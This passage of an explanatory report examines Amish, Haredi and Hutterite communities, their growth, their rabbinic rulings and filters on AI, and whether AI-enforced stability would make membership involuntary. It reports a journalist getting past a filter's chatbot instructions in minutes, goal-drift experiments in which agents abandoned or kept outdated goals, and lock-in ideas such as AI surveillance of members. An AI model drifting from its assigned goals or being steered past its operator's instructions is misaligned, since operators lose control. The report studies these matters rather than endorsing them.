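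These results weaken Kaufmann's general argument much more than Hanson's. Religious Americans are a group that people leave easily, and the share of Americans calling themselves religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. The Amish have about 3 daughters per woman and keep about 85 percent of their children, so p × F is about 2.6. Even with only three children per woman, or about 1.5 daughters, they would grow as long as they kept more than two-thirds of them. Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group with high enough fertility and few enough departures could grow indefinitely. Hanson's argument depends on whether any group can stay in that range as it becomes large.

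### What could slow the enclaves down

The Hutterites are probably the best evidence against Hanson's third step. Their birth rate has fallen by more than half, even though they are more isolated in daily life than most Amish. The New Order Amish have nearly stopped growing, judging by their age structure, but they are one of the less insular Amish groups, so Hanson could cite them as support.

Selection within the Amish might keep total growth high for some time. If the moderate churches grow more slowly while the Swartzentruber Amish keep having ten children per woman, the Swartzentrubers will become a larger share of the Amish and raise the overall growth rate again. This is the same selection argument on a smaller scale, and it also fails if the strictest families start having fewer children or if more of their children leave the church.

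Land limits how many Amish can farm more than it limits how large their population can grow. Suppose Amish households average six people and each farms 50 acres. The 9.8 million Amish of a century from now would need about 82 million acres, roughly 9 percent of American farmland. The 230 million of two centuries from now would need about 1.9 billion acres, more than twice the country's total farmland. If the men worked for wages and each household kept three acres for its horses, 230 million Amish could live on about 115 million acres.

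The Amish now rely mainly on outsiders for employers, customers and hospitals. If they became the majority, they would have to train their own surgeons and engineers or do without, and training them would mean dropping the rule that school ends at 14. Hanson concedes that such groups would have trouble running a whole economy and defending themselves. The Amish could not keep their present rules while growing that much, so their descendants might still be Amish by religion but live quite differently.

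Hanson also worries that the host society might become less tolerant as these groups grow. A declining but still powerful society could force them to adopt more of its culture, and their birth rates might then fall to everyone else's level. If he is right that nobody else will keep having enough children, this would raise the risk of extinction.

### Israel as a test case

Israel is the only country where a community of this kind is already large enough for official statisticians to plan around. In 2017 its Central Bureau of Statistics projected that the Haredim would grow from 11 percent of the population in 2015 to 32 percent in 2065. They are about 14 percent now.

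The Haredim avoid some of the limits the Amish face. Most prefer cities and apartment buildings, so they don't need farmland. They also accept more technology. Between 2008 and 2018 the share using the internet rose from 28 to 49 percent and more women took paid jobs, but the birth rate stayed at about 6.5 children per woman. A community can therefore keep a high birth rate without refusing technology, at least over a decade.

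The official projection puts the Haredim at a third of Israel's population, but it could be wrong. Some Israelis used to fear that Muslims would outnumber Jews because of their higher birth rate. The Muslim rate then fell steeply and is now below the Jewish rate, which held up. The Haredim also rely on other Israelis to do most of the fighting and pay most of the taxes. That arrangement is already in dispute, and it would be much harder to maintain if the Haredim were a third of the population instead of a seventh.

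The Haredim influence Israeli politics with a small share of the seats in parliament, so a community that votes can matter to a country long before it becomes a majority.

### Hanson's replies to his critics

Critics who expect selection to restore population growth soon think Hanson is too pessimistic. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he answers that selection did not visibly reverse the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires, or the falling birth rates of the last few centuries, so he is suspicious of models in which it would do so now. He accepts that it might, and says this would be good news. His ancient examples are weak, because nobody has reliable birth rates for Rome. The recent centuries are better evidence, though contraception has probably strengthened selection for people who want children, since couples no longer have large families by default.

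Others think his forecast extends a trend absurdly far. Hanson has replied that he knows the projection is naive and doesn't claim that it is very likely, only likelier than any other specific scenario. That is a much weaker claim than the title about "future overlords" suggests, because the likeliest of many scenarios can still be improbable.

The blog post *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* offers the simpler explanation that these groups have high birth rates because they keep women at home and poorly educated. This must be part of the explanation for the Amish, but restricting women doesn't reliably keep birth rates high. Saudi Arabia restricted women's work and travel for decades, and its birth rate still fell to around replacement level.

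Another objection is that Hanson has no reason to complain. He believes that cultures, like species, stay healthy when badly adapted ones die out and better-adapted ones replace them. If so, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out, selection would be working as it should if the Amish replaced liberal Westerners. Hanson's stated worries, such as the loss of liberal values and several centuries of little innovation, are those of someone inside the losing culture. In the 2024 talk under discussion, he said of an Amish takeover, "It's not that terrible", and then called it "pretty bad".

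Hanson argues in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that replacement by the Amish or Haredim might reset culture to a healthier state, but that their culture would then drift as badly as ours unless they were better at limiting change or kept more variety and competition among themselves. If he is right, the number of cultures matters more in the long run than which one replaces ours.

Hanson also has advice for people who want their science or institutions to survive. They should work out which parts an Amish-like successor would value for its own reasons, separate those from the rest, and make them simple enough to try easily. He warns against hiding modern values in useful knowledge, because the successors would notice. He bases this on medieval monks, who he thinks discarded what offended them. But monks also discarded Christian works they had no use for, as the scraped manuscripts of Bobbio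 show, so Hanson's advice about usefulness is more important than his advice about avoiding offense.

### Experiments in living

An enclave that never grows could still matter if other people learn from it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people are fallible and therefore need different "experiments of living" to test in practice how good each way of life is. He thought Europe had kept improving because its nations, classes and individuals were so unlike one another, and he feared that growing uniformity would end that improvement.

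Mill strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy but opposed sending a force to suppress it, as long as the Mormons left other people alone and let dissatisfied members leave. Yet an Amish community is an odd example of the experiments in living he wanted, because its members have little room to experiment. Mill thought that someone who does a thing only because it is the custom makes no choice, and an Amish congregation asks its members to follow custom in dress, work and worship.

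Robert Nozick made a version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that does not require individuals to be original. He argued that no single community could be best for everyone because people differ so much. The best society would therefore be a framework in which anyone could found a community and persuade others to join. A community could impose rules that a state should not, because its members could move elsewhere. Nobody would have to design the ideal community in advance, since people would abandon bad communities and copy good ones.

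These communities fit Nozick's framework only in part. It relies on adults comparing communities and choosing one, but almost nobody joins the Amish from outside. The only large-scale test of the community's appeal is whether its own children stay, and they may stay because leaving is too hard. Nozick thought children should somehow learn what alternatives exist, but admitted that their home community might want to keep that knowledge from them.

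William MacAskill applies a similar idea to the far future in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Earlier generations accepted slavery, so our own moral views probably include serious mistakes we can't yet see. He therefore wants a "morally exploratory world", with many cultures and political systems, free speech and easy migration, where better ideas win by persuading people. Fixing any one set of values too early could make our mistakes permanent. On this view, an enclave is useful even if most of its beliefs are wrong, since it may be right about something everyone else has forgotten.

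The enclaves may add less variety than their number suggests. If ten unrelated communities each had a 10 percent chance of preserving some practice that the rest of the world will later need, the chance that at least one of them preserved it would be about 65 percent. But the Amish, Hutterites and Old Colony Mennonites share their ancestry and most of their theology, so if one of them lacks something, the others probably do too. Three Anabaptist groups are therefore less likely to preserve such a practice than one Anabaptist group, one Haredi town and one monastery.

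### Do outsiders learn anything?

Enclaves do little to share what they know. Few Amish people write for outsiders, and most of what the public hears about them comes from tourism and television.

Researchers can learn from such communities. In 2016 the geneticist Carole Ober and her colleagues published a comparison of Amish and Hutterite schoolchildren, who have similar ancestry and many similar habits. Asthma was about four times as common among the Hutterites. Amish families keep dairy cows close to the house and farm with horses, while Hutterite colonies use large industrial barns away from their homes. Dust from Amish houses also protected mice against asthma-like symptoms, which suggests that early contact with barn microbes protects the children. The study had only 60 children, but it would have been hard to do without two such communities.

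Learning about values is harder, because people who admire these communities can't easily adopt one practice without the others. Many parents might like the Amish habit of asking what a device will do to family life before buying it. It works among the Amish because a whole district decides together and members who break the rule have to answer to the district. A single family that bans smartphones leaves its children as the only ones in their class without them.

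The Quakers show that a small religious community can change the morals of a civilization. In the 1770s, when slavery was legal throughout the colonies, American Quaker meetings began expelling members who refused to free their slaves. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee that began the campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. But the Quakers succeeded by petitioning, publishing and working with people of other churches, and in the following century they lost many of their young people and much of their distinctive way of life.

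The Old Order Amish faced a similar choice during the mission movement of the 1950s and opted for separation over outreach. This suggests that keeping values fixed conflicts with spreading them, because the contact a community needs to influence outsiders also exposes it to their influence.

A more serious objection is that if a society tolerates an enclave partly for what others may learn from it, the enclave's children bear most of the risk without having chosen to live there. The rapes in Bolivia's Manitoba Colony show how dangerous isolation can be. No child chooses its upbringing, which may justify letting parents raise their children as they see fit, but it doesn't justify leaving children in danger so that others can learn from their community.

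The case for diversity is also a reason to protect members' freedom to leave. If members can't leave, their staying isn't evidence of whether the way of life is good. Former members are also among the few people who have lived both ways and can compare them. Making it easy for young people to leave is fairer to them and helps everyone else learn more from the community.

### When would local lock-in become global?

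As long as only small communities keep their values fixed, everyone else remains free to change theirs. This could stop being true in three ways.

**One group expands without limit.** This is Hanson's scenario, but growth alone would not make the group's values permanent for everyone. The Amish have split repeatedly even as a small group, and after another ten doublings their descendants would probably disagree about a great deal. An Amish majority would also lack the army and central government it would need to stop other people from living differently. A group that grew as fast and was willing to use force would be a much greater danger.

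**All groups adopt the same values.** This could happen without conquest, through trade, schools, media and migration. Hanson thinks it has largely happened already among the world's elites, as thousands of peasant cultures gave way to national ones and then to a single global one. This convergence would become lock-in if the shared values also stopped changing, but the shared culture is still changing, and Hanson's complaint is that it changes rapidly without competition. The survival of the Amish would not prevent lock-in, because Forethought's definition of global lock-in concerns only powerful actors, such as a world government that held its values fixed for a million years.

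Enclaves would no longer serve the purpose that Mill and MacAskill have in mind if the host society could no longer change. A state might make its constitution impossible to amend, or a ruling group might become impossible to remove. Such a society could still tolerate enclaves, perhaps because they are harmless and attract tourists, but nobody with power could act on anything learned from them. Medieval monasteries mattered to later Europe because Charlemagne's court wanted their books and was able to use them.

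MacAskill notes that preventing lock-in may require locking something in. A world that wanted to keep exploring different values would need lasting rules, such as free speech and the right to move, and would have to stop any one group from abolishing them. The Amish already depend on such rules. They can keep their own values fixed because the society around them has stayed fairly tolerant while its views on most other things have changed.

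## How are these communities responding to AI, and what does AI change for them?

Most of these communities had settled their rules on phones and the internet before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those rules now block less than they used to, because anyone can reach a chatbot by call or text, even from a phone with no browser. Haredi rabbis have responded with bans, a planned fast and new filters, while some Amish business owners have started using chatbots at work.

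### Rabbinic rulings

In the spring of 2023, more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver movement issued a letter banning AI and naming OpenAI in particular, the Jewish news agency JTA reported. Skver is a Hasidic group, one of many Haredi communities that each follow a hereditary leader, the rebbe. A rabbi's secretary confirmed the letter to the news site Shtetl. That June, according to the journal Sapir, 25 well-known Haredi rabbis signed a wider ban. The text, translated in Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI*, forbids AI chat by telephone, text or computer, even for business.

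Days after the Skver letter, Moishy Goldstein, a Hasidic music producer in Brooklyn, launched Kosher.Chat, a chatbot whose answers were meant to suit Orthodox Jews. He told The Jerusalem Post that a friend had suggested it as a way to meet the Skver rabbis' concerns. According to Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025), he built it on technology from OpenAI, the company the rabbis had named.

Some later rulings distinguish between users or purposes. The Karlin-Stolin Hasidim barred teenagers from using AI on their own, according to *Hasidic group bans use of AI* (2025), a post on the blog Diplomat Daily, which is a weak source. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) reports that the leaders of Ger, one of the largest Hasidic groups in Israel, forbade open-ended conversation with a chatbot, even for earning a living. They did allow limited, filtered use of tools that produce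 technical output, supervised by an oversight center.

The largest coordinated effort began in Lakewood, New Jersey, on January 4, 2026, when heads of yeshivas and elders of several Hasidic dynasties met to discuss AI. They called for a day of prayer and fasting, told schools to address AI that day, and agreed to promote phones and phone lines that block it (Lakewood Alerts, *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*). Leaders still had not set a date for the fast at a second meeting that week (Lakewood Alerts, *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*). About 5,000 students came to a later gathering in a high school gym (Lakewood Alerts, *5,000+ Bochurim Pack Lakewood High School Gym For Landmark AI Asifa*).

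The rabbis objected to the internet mainly because of heresy and pornography. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, based on interviews with people who attended, reports broader objections to AI. One rabbi said that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will handle friction badly at home. Another leader objected to ready-made Torah commentary because the effort of study is itself holy. Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli rabbi whom Spiriton interviewed, worries most about authority, because a rabbi gives one ruling, whereas a chatbot lists every opinion and lets the user pick the easiest. This seems the most serious threat to the community's stability, because Haredim take many ordinary decisions to a rabbi.

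The bans do not bind everyone. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* reports that some Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood meeting and argued that AI has legitimate uses. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94 percent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it about religious law (NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ*). People who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than those who don't, so the true share of weekly users may be much lower.

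Keene expects Haredi leaders to compromise on AI as they did on the internet. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. The leaders had wanted a total ban but soon settled for filters. Online trade now supports many Haredi families.

### Filters that leak

Many Haredim carry "kosher" phones, which have filtered internet access or none. By February 2026 several makers had also blocked AI chatbots, according to Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Orthodox educators. It advises yeshivas to block a short list of chatbot phone numbers on their own lines. This would stop most calls, but no list can be complete because anyone can set up a forwarding number.

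The newsletter also argues that a chatbot on a basic phone is riskier than one on an office computer. An office worker with internet access uses AI for particular tasks and has other sources, but someone with no other access may ask the chatbot every question, so that it becomes a "window to the world". This is a good point, and it implies that the households with the strictest rules are most at risk from a gap in them.

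Filtering chatbots on computers works poorly so far. Spiriton tested a public computer center in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv, that used the strictest filter. The filtering company adds its own instructions to the chatbot, but Spiriton got past them in a few minutes. The chatbot then discussed homosexuality and theologies without a God, and encouraged a user posing as a yeshiva student to enlist in the army. The tester was a determined journalist, not a typical user, so the test shows only that the filter is easy to defeat.

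People may also remove a filter that is too strict. David, a 32-year-old Haredi man, told Spiriton that friends had removed theirs because the filters made AI useless for work. The founder of the Technology Awareness Group, which filters devices for Orthodox Jews, admits that the group cannot yet control AI effectively. Another filtering service, Geder Filtering in Monsey, New York, charges about $16 a month and says it uses AI to block unsuitable material, according to a promotional article by Glenn in *Snapshot*.

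### Computers and chatbots in Amish country

Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite in Lancaster County, has sold computers to Amish and Mennonite businesses since 2004. The computers have word processing, spreadsheets, accounting and design software, but no internet, email, games or music. They are all alike, and buyers cannot add programs. He sells about 400 a year.

The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026) reports Hoover's view that some communities later banned the machines for being too close to ordinary computers. He thinks communities more often wanted additional programs, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world". He says he probably made a mistake by never asking the church for permission, and he expects a large split among the Lancaster Amish over smartphones.

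The journalist Erik German visited members of the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio, who are Old Order Amish and use chatbots for their businesses. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) reprints the opening of his New York Magazine report. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, belongs to a church that rejected smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. His relative Ian, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, said he would have to close his business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail (Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*).

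Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, 21, called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone when he needed information about an excavating machine and was away from a computer. An Amish reader commented that she had never heard of such a thing.

She is probably typical. Marcus Yoder, a historian in Holmes County, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish there are online, and that under 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is at most about 2,000 people, and probably far fewer, since the total includes small children. Nearly everything reporters have written about Amish chatbot use comes from this one family.

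The Wengerds mostly keep AI at work. John Wengerd, 19, said he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he is riding a horse or feeding chickens. A rule about where a machine is kept may hold better than a filter, since neighbors can see a computer in a house but not what someone asks it. The rule still has gaps, since people can carry a flip phone anywhere, and Daniel Wengerd's wife noticed that he had used ChatGPT to help write her Valentine.

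There is much less evidence about Hutterites and enclosed monasteries. Hutterite colonies already farm with modern machinery, so AI could arrive in their tractors and barn controls without anyone deciding to adopt a chatbot. The Vatican's 2018 instruction *Cor Orans* lets a monastery of Catholic nuns use communications media for information, training or work on terms that the community decides. It predates today's chatbots, and monasteries may apply it very differently.

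### Should everyone copy the Amish?

The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to use. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Brian Boyd urges Americans to make such choices about AI deliberately.

Boyd argues that AI companies claim to speak for all of humanity and many of their critics claim to speak for the oppressed, but neither approach to AI ethics helps a family, a parish or a school decide what to do. He proposes that people who share a way of life first work out what they want from it, and then accept only the uses of AI that serve it. Parents already do something like this when a group of families agrees to delay giving their children smartphones, which makes it easier for each family to refuse.

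He also wants developers to build several AIs, each trained in one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism, instead of trying to build one wise AI for everyone. An experiment of roughly this kind already exists. In 2025 members of Chabad, a Hasidic movement that embraces new technology, asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel for a chatbot based on Jewish religious texts. The result, Rav Dicta, answers from rabbinic literature, though Koppel says it should not replace a rabbi.

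Boyd admits that his proposal needs a group whose members agree enough to make decisions together. A school superintendent who answers to parents with opposed ideas of education cannot simply ask what "we" want. Boyd hopes people will rebuild such communities, but that would take much longer than it takes AI companies to release a new model.

The Amish method also depends on conditions that Boyd's readers mostly lack, such as a baptismal vow to obey the Ordnung. An Amish district can wait before adopting a technology, but a country cannot easily do so if its rivals adopt AI first. And the method works best on a technology that stays the same after the church has judged it. For example, Lewis Wengerd's church approved flip phones before they could be used to reach a chatbot.

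The useful part of the proposal is probably modest. A family, school or workplace can decide where to allow AI before habits form, as the Wengerds have largely done.

### Easier isolation, easier leaving

AI could make isolation easier. At present, a community that wants its children to learn science usually has to accept outside teachers or websites. An AI tutor restricted to approved material could teach algebra without either, and good filters could let adults trade online while seeing little else of the internet. Communities have begun to use AI in filtering, but the tutor remains conjecture, since there is no documented case of an enclave building its schools around one. Spiriton points out that the same tools could teach Haredim the mathematics and languages that their leaders leave out of their schooling, which would help them find work outside.

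In at least one documented case, a person used a chatbot while leaving an insular religious community. Malki, 21, grew up in a Hasidic community near Tel Aviv and left about a year before Spiriton interviewed her. She had learned to think of the outside world as monstrous, and she was too afraid to contact the organizations that help people leave. Her parents were trying to marry her off quickly when she began using a chatbot. She started with everyday questions, then asked about jobs, how to tell her parents, and whether she was allowed to be angry with them.

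Ebaugh found that people who leave a role usually look at alternatives before they reach a turning point, and a chatbot let Malki do this in private. The chatbot could not give her a place to live or replace her family. One woman's account cannot show that AI increases departures, and Malki was already thinking about leaving and might have left anyway. Any effect would take years to appear in retention figures.

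The effect could be largest where leaving is now hardest. A woman in a Bolivian colony who speaks only Low German could in principle use a chatbot to translate, find a shelter and learn her legal rights. This is conjecture, and it depends on her having a phone that nobody else checks and a chatbot that works well in her language.

### Carpenters and bookkeepers

Automation could help or hurt the Amish economy. Chatbots mostly do office work, and few Amish have office jobs. If software makes accounting and design cheap while houses still need carpenters, Amish builders could earn more compared with their neighbors. Buyers may also pay extra for handmade goods once machine-made ones become even cheaper. But capable factory robots would threaten settlements like Geauga that rely on factory wages, and men with eight years of schooling would have trouble moving into other trades.

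These effects remain conjecture, but what Hoover and Ian Wengerd say shows that Amish firms already face pressure to use digital tools. Suppose a workshop has sales of $1 million and a profit of $80,000. If its competitors use AI to cut office costs and lower their prices by 5 percent, the workshop must match them and loses $50,000 in revenue. Its profit falls to $30,000 unless it cuts costs too. Hoover sells his computers partly to keep people in their own small businesses, because he fears the influence of large factories. A church that bans AI may therefore lead some members to take jobs with even more outside contact.

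Haredi families look more exposed. Many of the men study full time, so their households depend on the women's wages, often from office or online work. Chuta's daughters work in graphic design and accounting and use AI regularly. If AI made such work much cheaper, the community would have less money to support study, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

AI could also weaken trust in the Amish name. Amish America describes "Melanskia", an AI-generated Amish woman whose 300,000 Instagram followers come for advice on food and health.

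### A state that needs its citizens less

The most speculative effect on these communities would come through the states they live in. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system seizes power. Economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, rulers have less reason to keep citizens content. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI, which leaves the remaining people with less influence.

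Governments granted Mennonites charters of privileges to attract farmers. A state with self-driving tractors would have little reason to make such promises.

But such a state might also have less reason to refuse exemptions. It would gain little by drafting yeshiva students if machines did the fighting, and the payroll taxes that the Amish don't pay would make little difference to its budget. Automation could make enclaves easier to tolerate, but their safety would depend on the rulers remaining indifferent or kind.

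Critics doubt the general argument. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied on the forum LessWrong that he was skeptical of this outcome if developers learn to make each AI system reliably do what its operators intend, at little extra cost. People advised by such systems could presumably see the danger and act on it. He worries more that a small group of people could use AI to seize power. Another objection is that governments court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote.

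Both replies are less reassuring for these communities than for everyone else, because the Amish mostly do not vote and a community that bans AI would have no AI advisers of its own.

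## Would stability enforced by AI make these communities involuntary?

A journalist got past the strictest Haredi filter in minutes, and Amish churches rely on neighbors to notice a computer in the house. More capable AI could be much better at both filtering and monitoring. It could also do things no bishop can, such as keep an exact record of what an earlier generation meant by a rule, or watch every member at once. AI-enforced stability means using AI in these ways to keep a community's rules or values from changing.

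Writers on lock-in nearly always discuss governments or whole civilizations, and there seems to be no published work on AI-enforced stability in small communities. The reasoning about enclaves below, including the five tests and the three designs, is this report's own.

### How AI could keep a rule from changing

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper on lock-in that advanced AI could preserve almost any set of values for millions of years. This would involve storing the values without loss, keeping AI systems loyal to them, and stopping rivals.

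Writing preserves little beyond the words themselves. Amish ministers deciding whether to allow e-bikes cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible or the Dordrecht Confession what they think. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with a community's elders until it gave the answers they would give. The community could then store it and consult it centuries later.

Digital storage can be almost error-free because a computer can keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, the majority would be wrong there about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. Keeping copies in different places also protects against fire and war, as it did for monastic libraries.

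A perfectly stored AI could still change once it starts work, because it has to learn about the world, and what it learns might alter what it values. The three authors suggest several safeguards:

- For a hard decision, start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has learned nothing since and so has had no chance to drift.
- Start several copies, describe the case to each in a different order, and see whether they agree.
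- Reset systems that do routine work, and have fresher copies supervise those that need long experience.
- Let many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote, which cancels random drift.
- Avoid any question that keeps causing disagreement.

An institution that was very afraid of drift could extend the last safeguard by halting all philosophy and new technology. Even an incoherent set of values might then survive, because nobody would examine it.

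To stop rivals, a dominant institution could assign an AI to watch each person. At 2022 prices, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more rented for about $10 an hour. Watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching a Hutterite colony of 150 people about $13 million. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the cost for the colony to about $130,000 a year. Checking only phones and cameras would cost much less.

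This part of the argument depends on an institution having uncontested military and economic power. An enclave has no such power over outsiders, so it could watch only its own members.

### Changing what people want

William MacAskill describes two further mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), both of which work on people instead of rules.

One way to enforce stability is to design the next generation's preferences. Developers will choose what most future AI systems want, and with enough technology parents could probably choose what their biological children want too. MacAskill thinks people in a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely because someone would have designed them to, so their rulers would have no need to spy on them. The same technology could keep a society's morals from changing even without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science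 advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who design children to share their morals would end it.

The other mechanism is choosing to fix one's own beliefs. A believer might decide to become so certain of a religion that no evidence could change his mind. Such a choice can last because the person also wants to keep it, for example if someone wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep wanting this. MacAskill expects that social pressure could spread the practice beyond extremists. The pressure could be strong in an enclave. If a church made permanent certainty a condition of baptism, young people would have to accept it to marry.

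Nobody can yet change human beliefs this precisely. An AI tutor would be a milder and much more likely tool, and it could reinforce a community's beliefs even if nobody planned it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people and an AI that learn from each other's stated beliefs. If they trust each other enough, they become confident in something false. In an example with 101 participants, this happens if the people and the AI each give the other's beliefs more than a tenth of the weight they give their own evidence.

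The example fits a simple rule if 100 people learn only through one AI, and the AI learns from all of them. Lock-in then occurs when

number of people × their trust in the AI × its trust in them > 1

With 100 people, trust of 0.1 on both sides is at the threshold (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). The threshold is 0.2 on both sides for a school of 25 pupils and 0.5 for a family of four. A whole Amish district sharing one AI would therefore reach the threshold with less trust in it than a single family would. The model leaves out forces that pull people back toward the truth, and how these would balance the feedback is an open question.

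### Reasons to doubt that it would work

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident about storage and about the power of a dominant institution. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because they know of no argument that rules out every source of drift. They also assume that developers will learn to give AI systems the intended goals.

Experiments on whether AI agents keep their assigned goals have had mixed results so far. In their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, Arike and colleagues found that every agent they tested tended to move away from its goal during long runs with competing pressures. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions. Newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that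 had already drifted, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in all settings.

This matters for a community that wants one AI to check another. A supervisor that reads a drifting system's records could start to drift too, but a fresh copy without the records would lack the context to judge. The experiments were short simulations, with ten runs per model in the stock market one, so they don't show how a system would behave over decades.

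A fixed rule also needs a fixed interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five AI models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from those Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, usually reduced the disagreement. All five tended to read rules broadly, so a vote among them would not correct errors that come from reading a rule too broadly.

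Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that a system that never dies can still change its values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and yet change what they stand for, and software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously but admits that his argument for it is underdeveloped. He thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove.

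An enclave would face that problem every day, because it lives inside a much stronger society. It would probably also have to rent or copy its AI from outsiders. Kosher.Chat ran on OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI could have changed its answers. An enclave could avoid this by running a frozen copy on its own machines, but the copy's information about the outside world would become increasingly out of date.

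### Would AI remove the four sources of instability?

AI would protect an enclave from some sources of instability much better than from others.

| Source of instability | What AI could do for an enclave | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Enforce a treaty with the host state | Nearly all of it, unless the host agrees |
| Aging and death | Preserve how earlier members understood the rules | Children must still decide to join, unless AI shapes what they want |
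| Technological or social change | Filter devices and suggest permitted substitutes | Outsiders keep inventing things, and members still trade with them |
| Internal rebellion | Detect rule-breaking early and settle disputes about what a rule means | Factions can still leave, unless AI stops them |

A treaty enforced by AI is the most attractive possibility for an enclave, because the promises that Russia and Canada made to the Mennonites did not last. MacAskill suggests that two countries could program all their police and military AI systems to obey a treaty and let each other verify that they had done so. An enclave with such a treaty would have a Privilegium that no later government could revoke. But host states mostly tolerate enclaves because they are little burden, so few would have reason to bind themselves permanently. A permanent exemption from vaccination would also be dangerous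 in an epidemic.

AI could keep an enclave from forgetting its traditions without harming anyone. For example, an AI teacher that preserved their teachings would have helped the Hutterites restore communal life. Preventing disagreement could harm people, because the community would have to shape its children's beliefs or keep dissenters from leaving.

### Five tests of voluntary membership

Whether a stable community is also a voluntary one depends on at least five things:

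1. Adult choice: members join as adults, through an act they could realistically have refused.
2. Knowledge of alternatives: they know enough about how outsiders live to make a comparison.
3. Affordable exit: leaving doesn't cost so much in property, family contact or income that most people who want to go stay anyway.
4. Somewhere to go: there are outsiders who will accept them and employ them.
5. Power to revise: members can change the rules together without leaving.

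The first is the Anabaptists' own requirement. The next three come from the dispute about the right to leave, and the last is what Hirschman called voice.

Each test is a matter of degree, and no community passes all of them perfectly. The ability to leave and the ability to change the rules can partly make up for each other. A Carthusian monk has little influence over his order's statutes but can leave, while most citizens of a democracy would find it hard to emigrate but can vote. Members who can neither leave nor change the rules are the clearest case of involuntary membership, even if they joined freely.

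### Three designs

A community could use AI at its border, in its daily life or in the upbringing of its children. The table applies the five tests to each use.

| Test | AI guards the border | AI enforces rules inside | AI shapes children's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult choice | Passes | Passes for those who join knowing the rules | Fails, since they could hardly have refused |
| Knowledge of alternatives | Depends on what the filter blocks | Depends on what members may read | Can pass, but makes no difference |
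| Affordable exit | Passes if the AI only stops things coming in | At risk if the AI controls money or reports doubters | Can pass, but nobody uses it |
| Somewhere to go | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Power to revise | Passes if members control the filter | Fails if the AI protects the rules from the members | Members may vote but never want to |

An AI border guard would be similar to the internet filters that Haredi companies already offer. It could block pornography and gambling and still let a twenty-year-old read about apprenticeships, apartments and the experiences of former members. A filter that also blocked those subjects would fail the knowledge test, and a capable AI would block them far more thoroughly than a list of banned websites.

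Elders could also use the filter to monitor members. It has to read every message, so after a scandal they might ask it who wrote to whom. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes how a small amount of control can grow. A government that secures power for 10 years can use that time to secure 20 more, and then 40, and one that begins by entrenching only itself may later entrench its laws. A filter that keeps no records would make it harder for elders to start monitoring members.

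AI enforcement inside the community would threaten the way the Amish change their rules, because members would have no room to experiment first. If an AI had reported the first Amish builder who carried a cell phone, the church would probably have banned cell phones before anyone knew whether they were useful. Members could still vote twice a year, but without first trying what they were voting on.

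The answer depends largely on whether the AI protects the rules members last agreed on or the rules the founders wrote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few it endorses, such as change by vote. An AI that updated its rules after each council service could therefore pass the fifth test. Current systems might not do this reliably. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in an agent's instructions partway through a run, two of the models consistently kept pursuing the old one.

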